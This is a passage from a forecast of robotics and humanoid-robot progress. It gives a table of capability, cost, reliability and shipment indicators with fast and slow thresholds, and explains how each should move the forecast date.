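| Average success on XDOF's 16 physical two-armed tasks | 41.2% (November 2026) | Above 80% by June 2027 | Below 60% at the end of 2027 |
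| Complete washing-machine loads in Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid test | None, by any model (November 2026) | A model succeeds in 8 of 10 new scenes by the end of 2027 | No model has succeeded once by then |
| Model fees per success on the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC | $115 (November 2026) | $12 or less by November 2027 | Above $46 in November 2027 |
| Time between failures or requests for help in warehouse picking | 4 minutes, for older models | Over an hour by the end of 2028 | Under 15 minutes at the end of 2028 |
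| Share of humanoid shipments going to manufacturing and logistics | 18% (first half of 2026) | Above 50% in the second half of 2027 | Below 25% in the second half of 2027 |
| Humanoids shipped per quarter | Over 16,000 (third quarter of 2026) | Above 50,000 in the last quarter of 2027 | Below 25,000 in the last quarter of 2027 |

The first two indicators measure capability. The $12 and $46 cost thresholds come from Playground's projections at the fast and slow paces. The time between requests for help measures reliability. The last two rows cover demand and production.

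The sensitivity test shows roughly how far to move the date. If the capability indicators pass their early thresholds, the forecaster could shorten that stage from 1.5 years to 0.5, which makes the date one year earlier. If fees fall to $12 but nothing else changes, the date should barely move.

Several good results from one new model count as a single piece of evidence about general models. High shipments shouldn't move the forecast date much unless the share going to manual work also rises.
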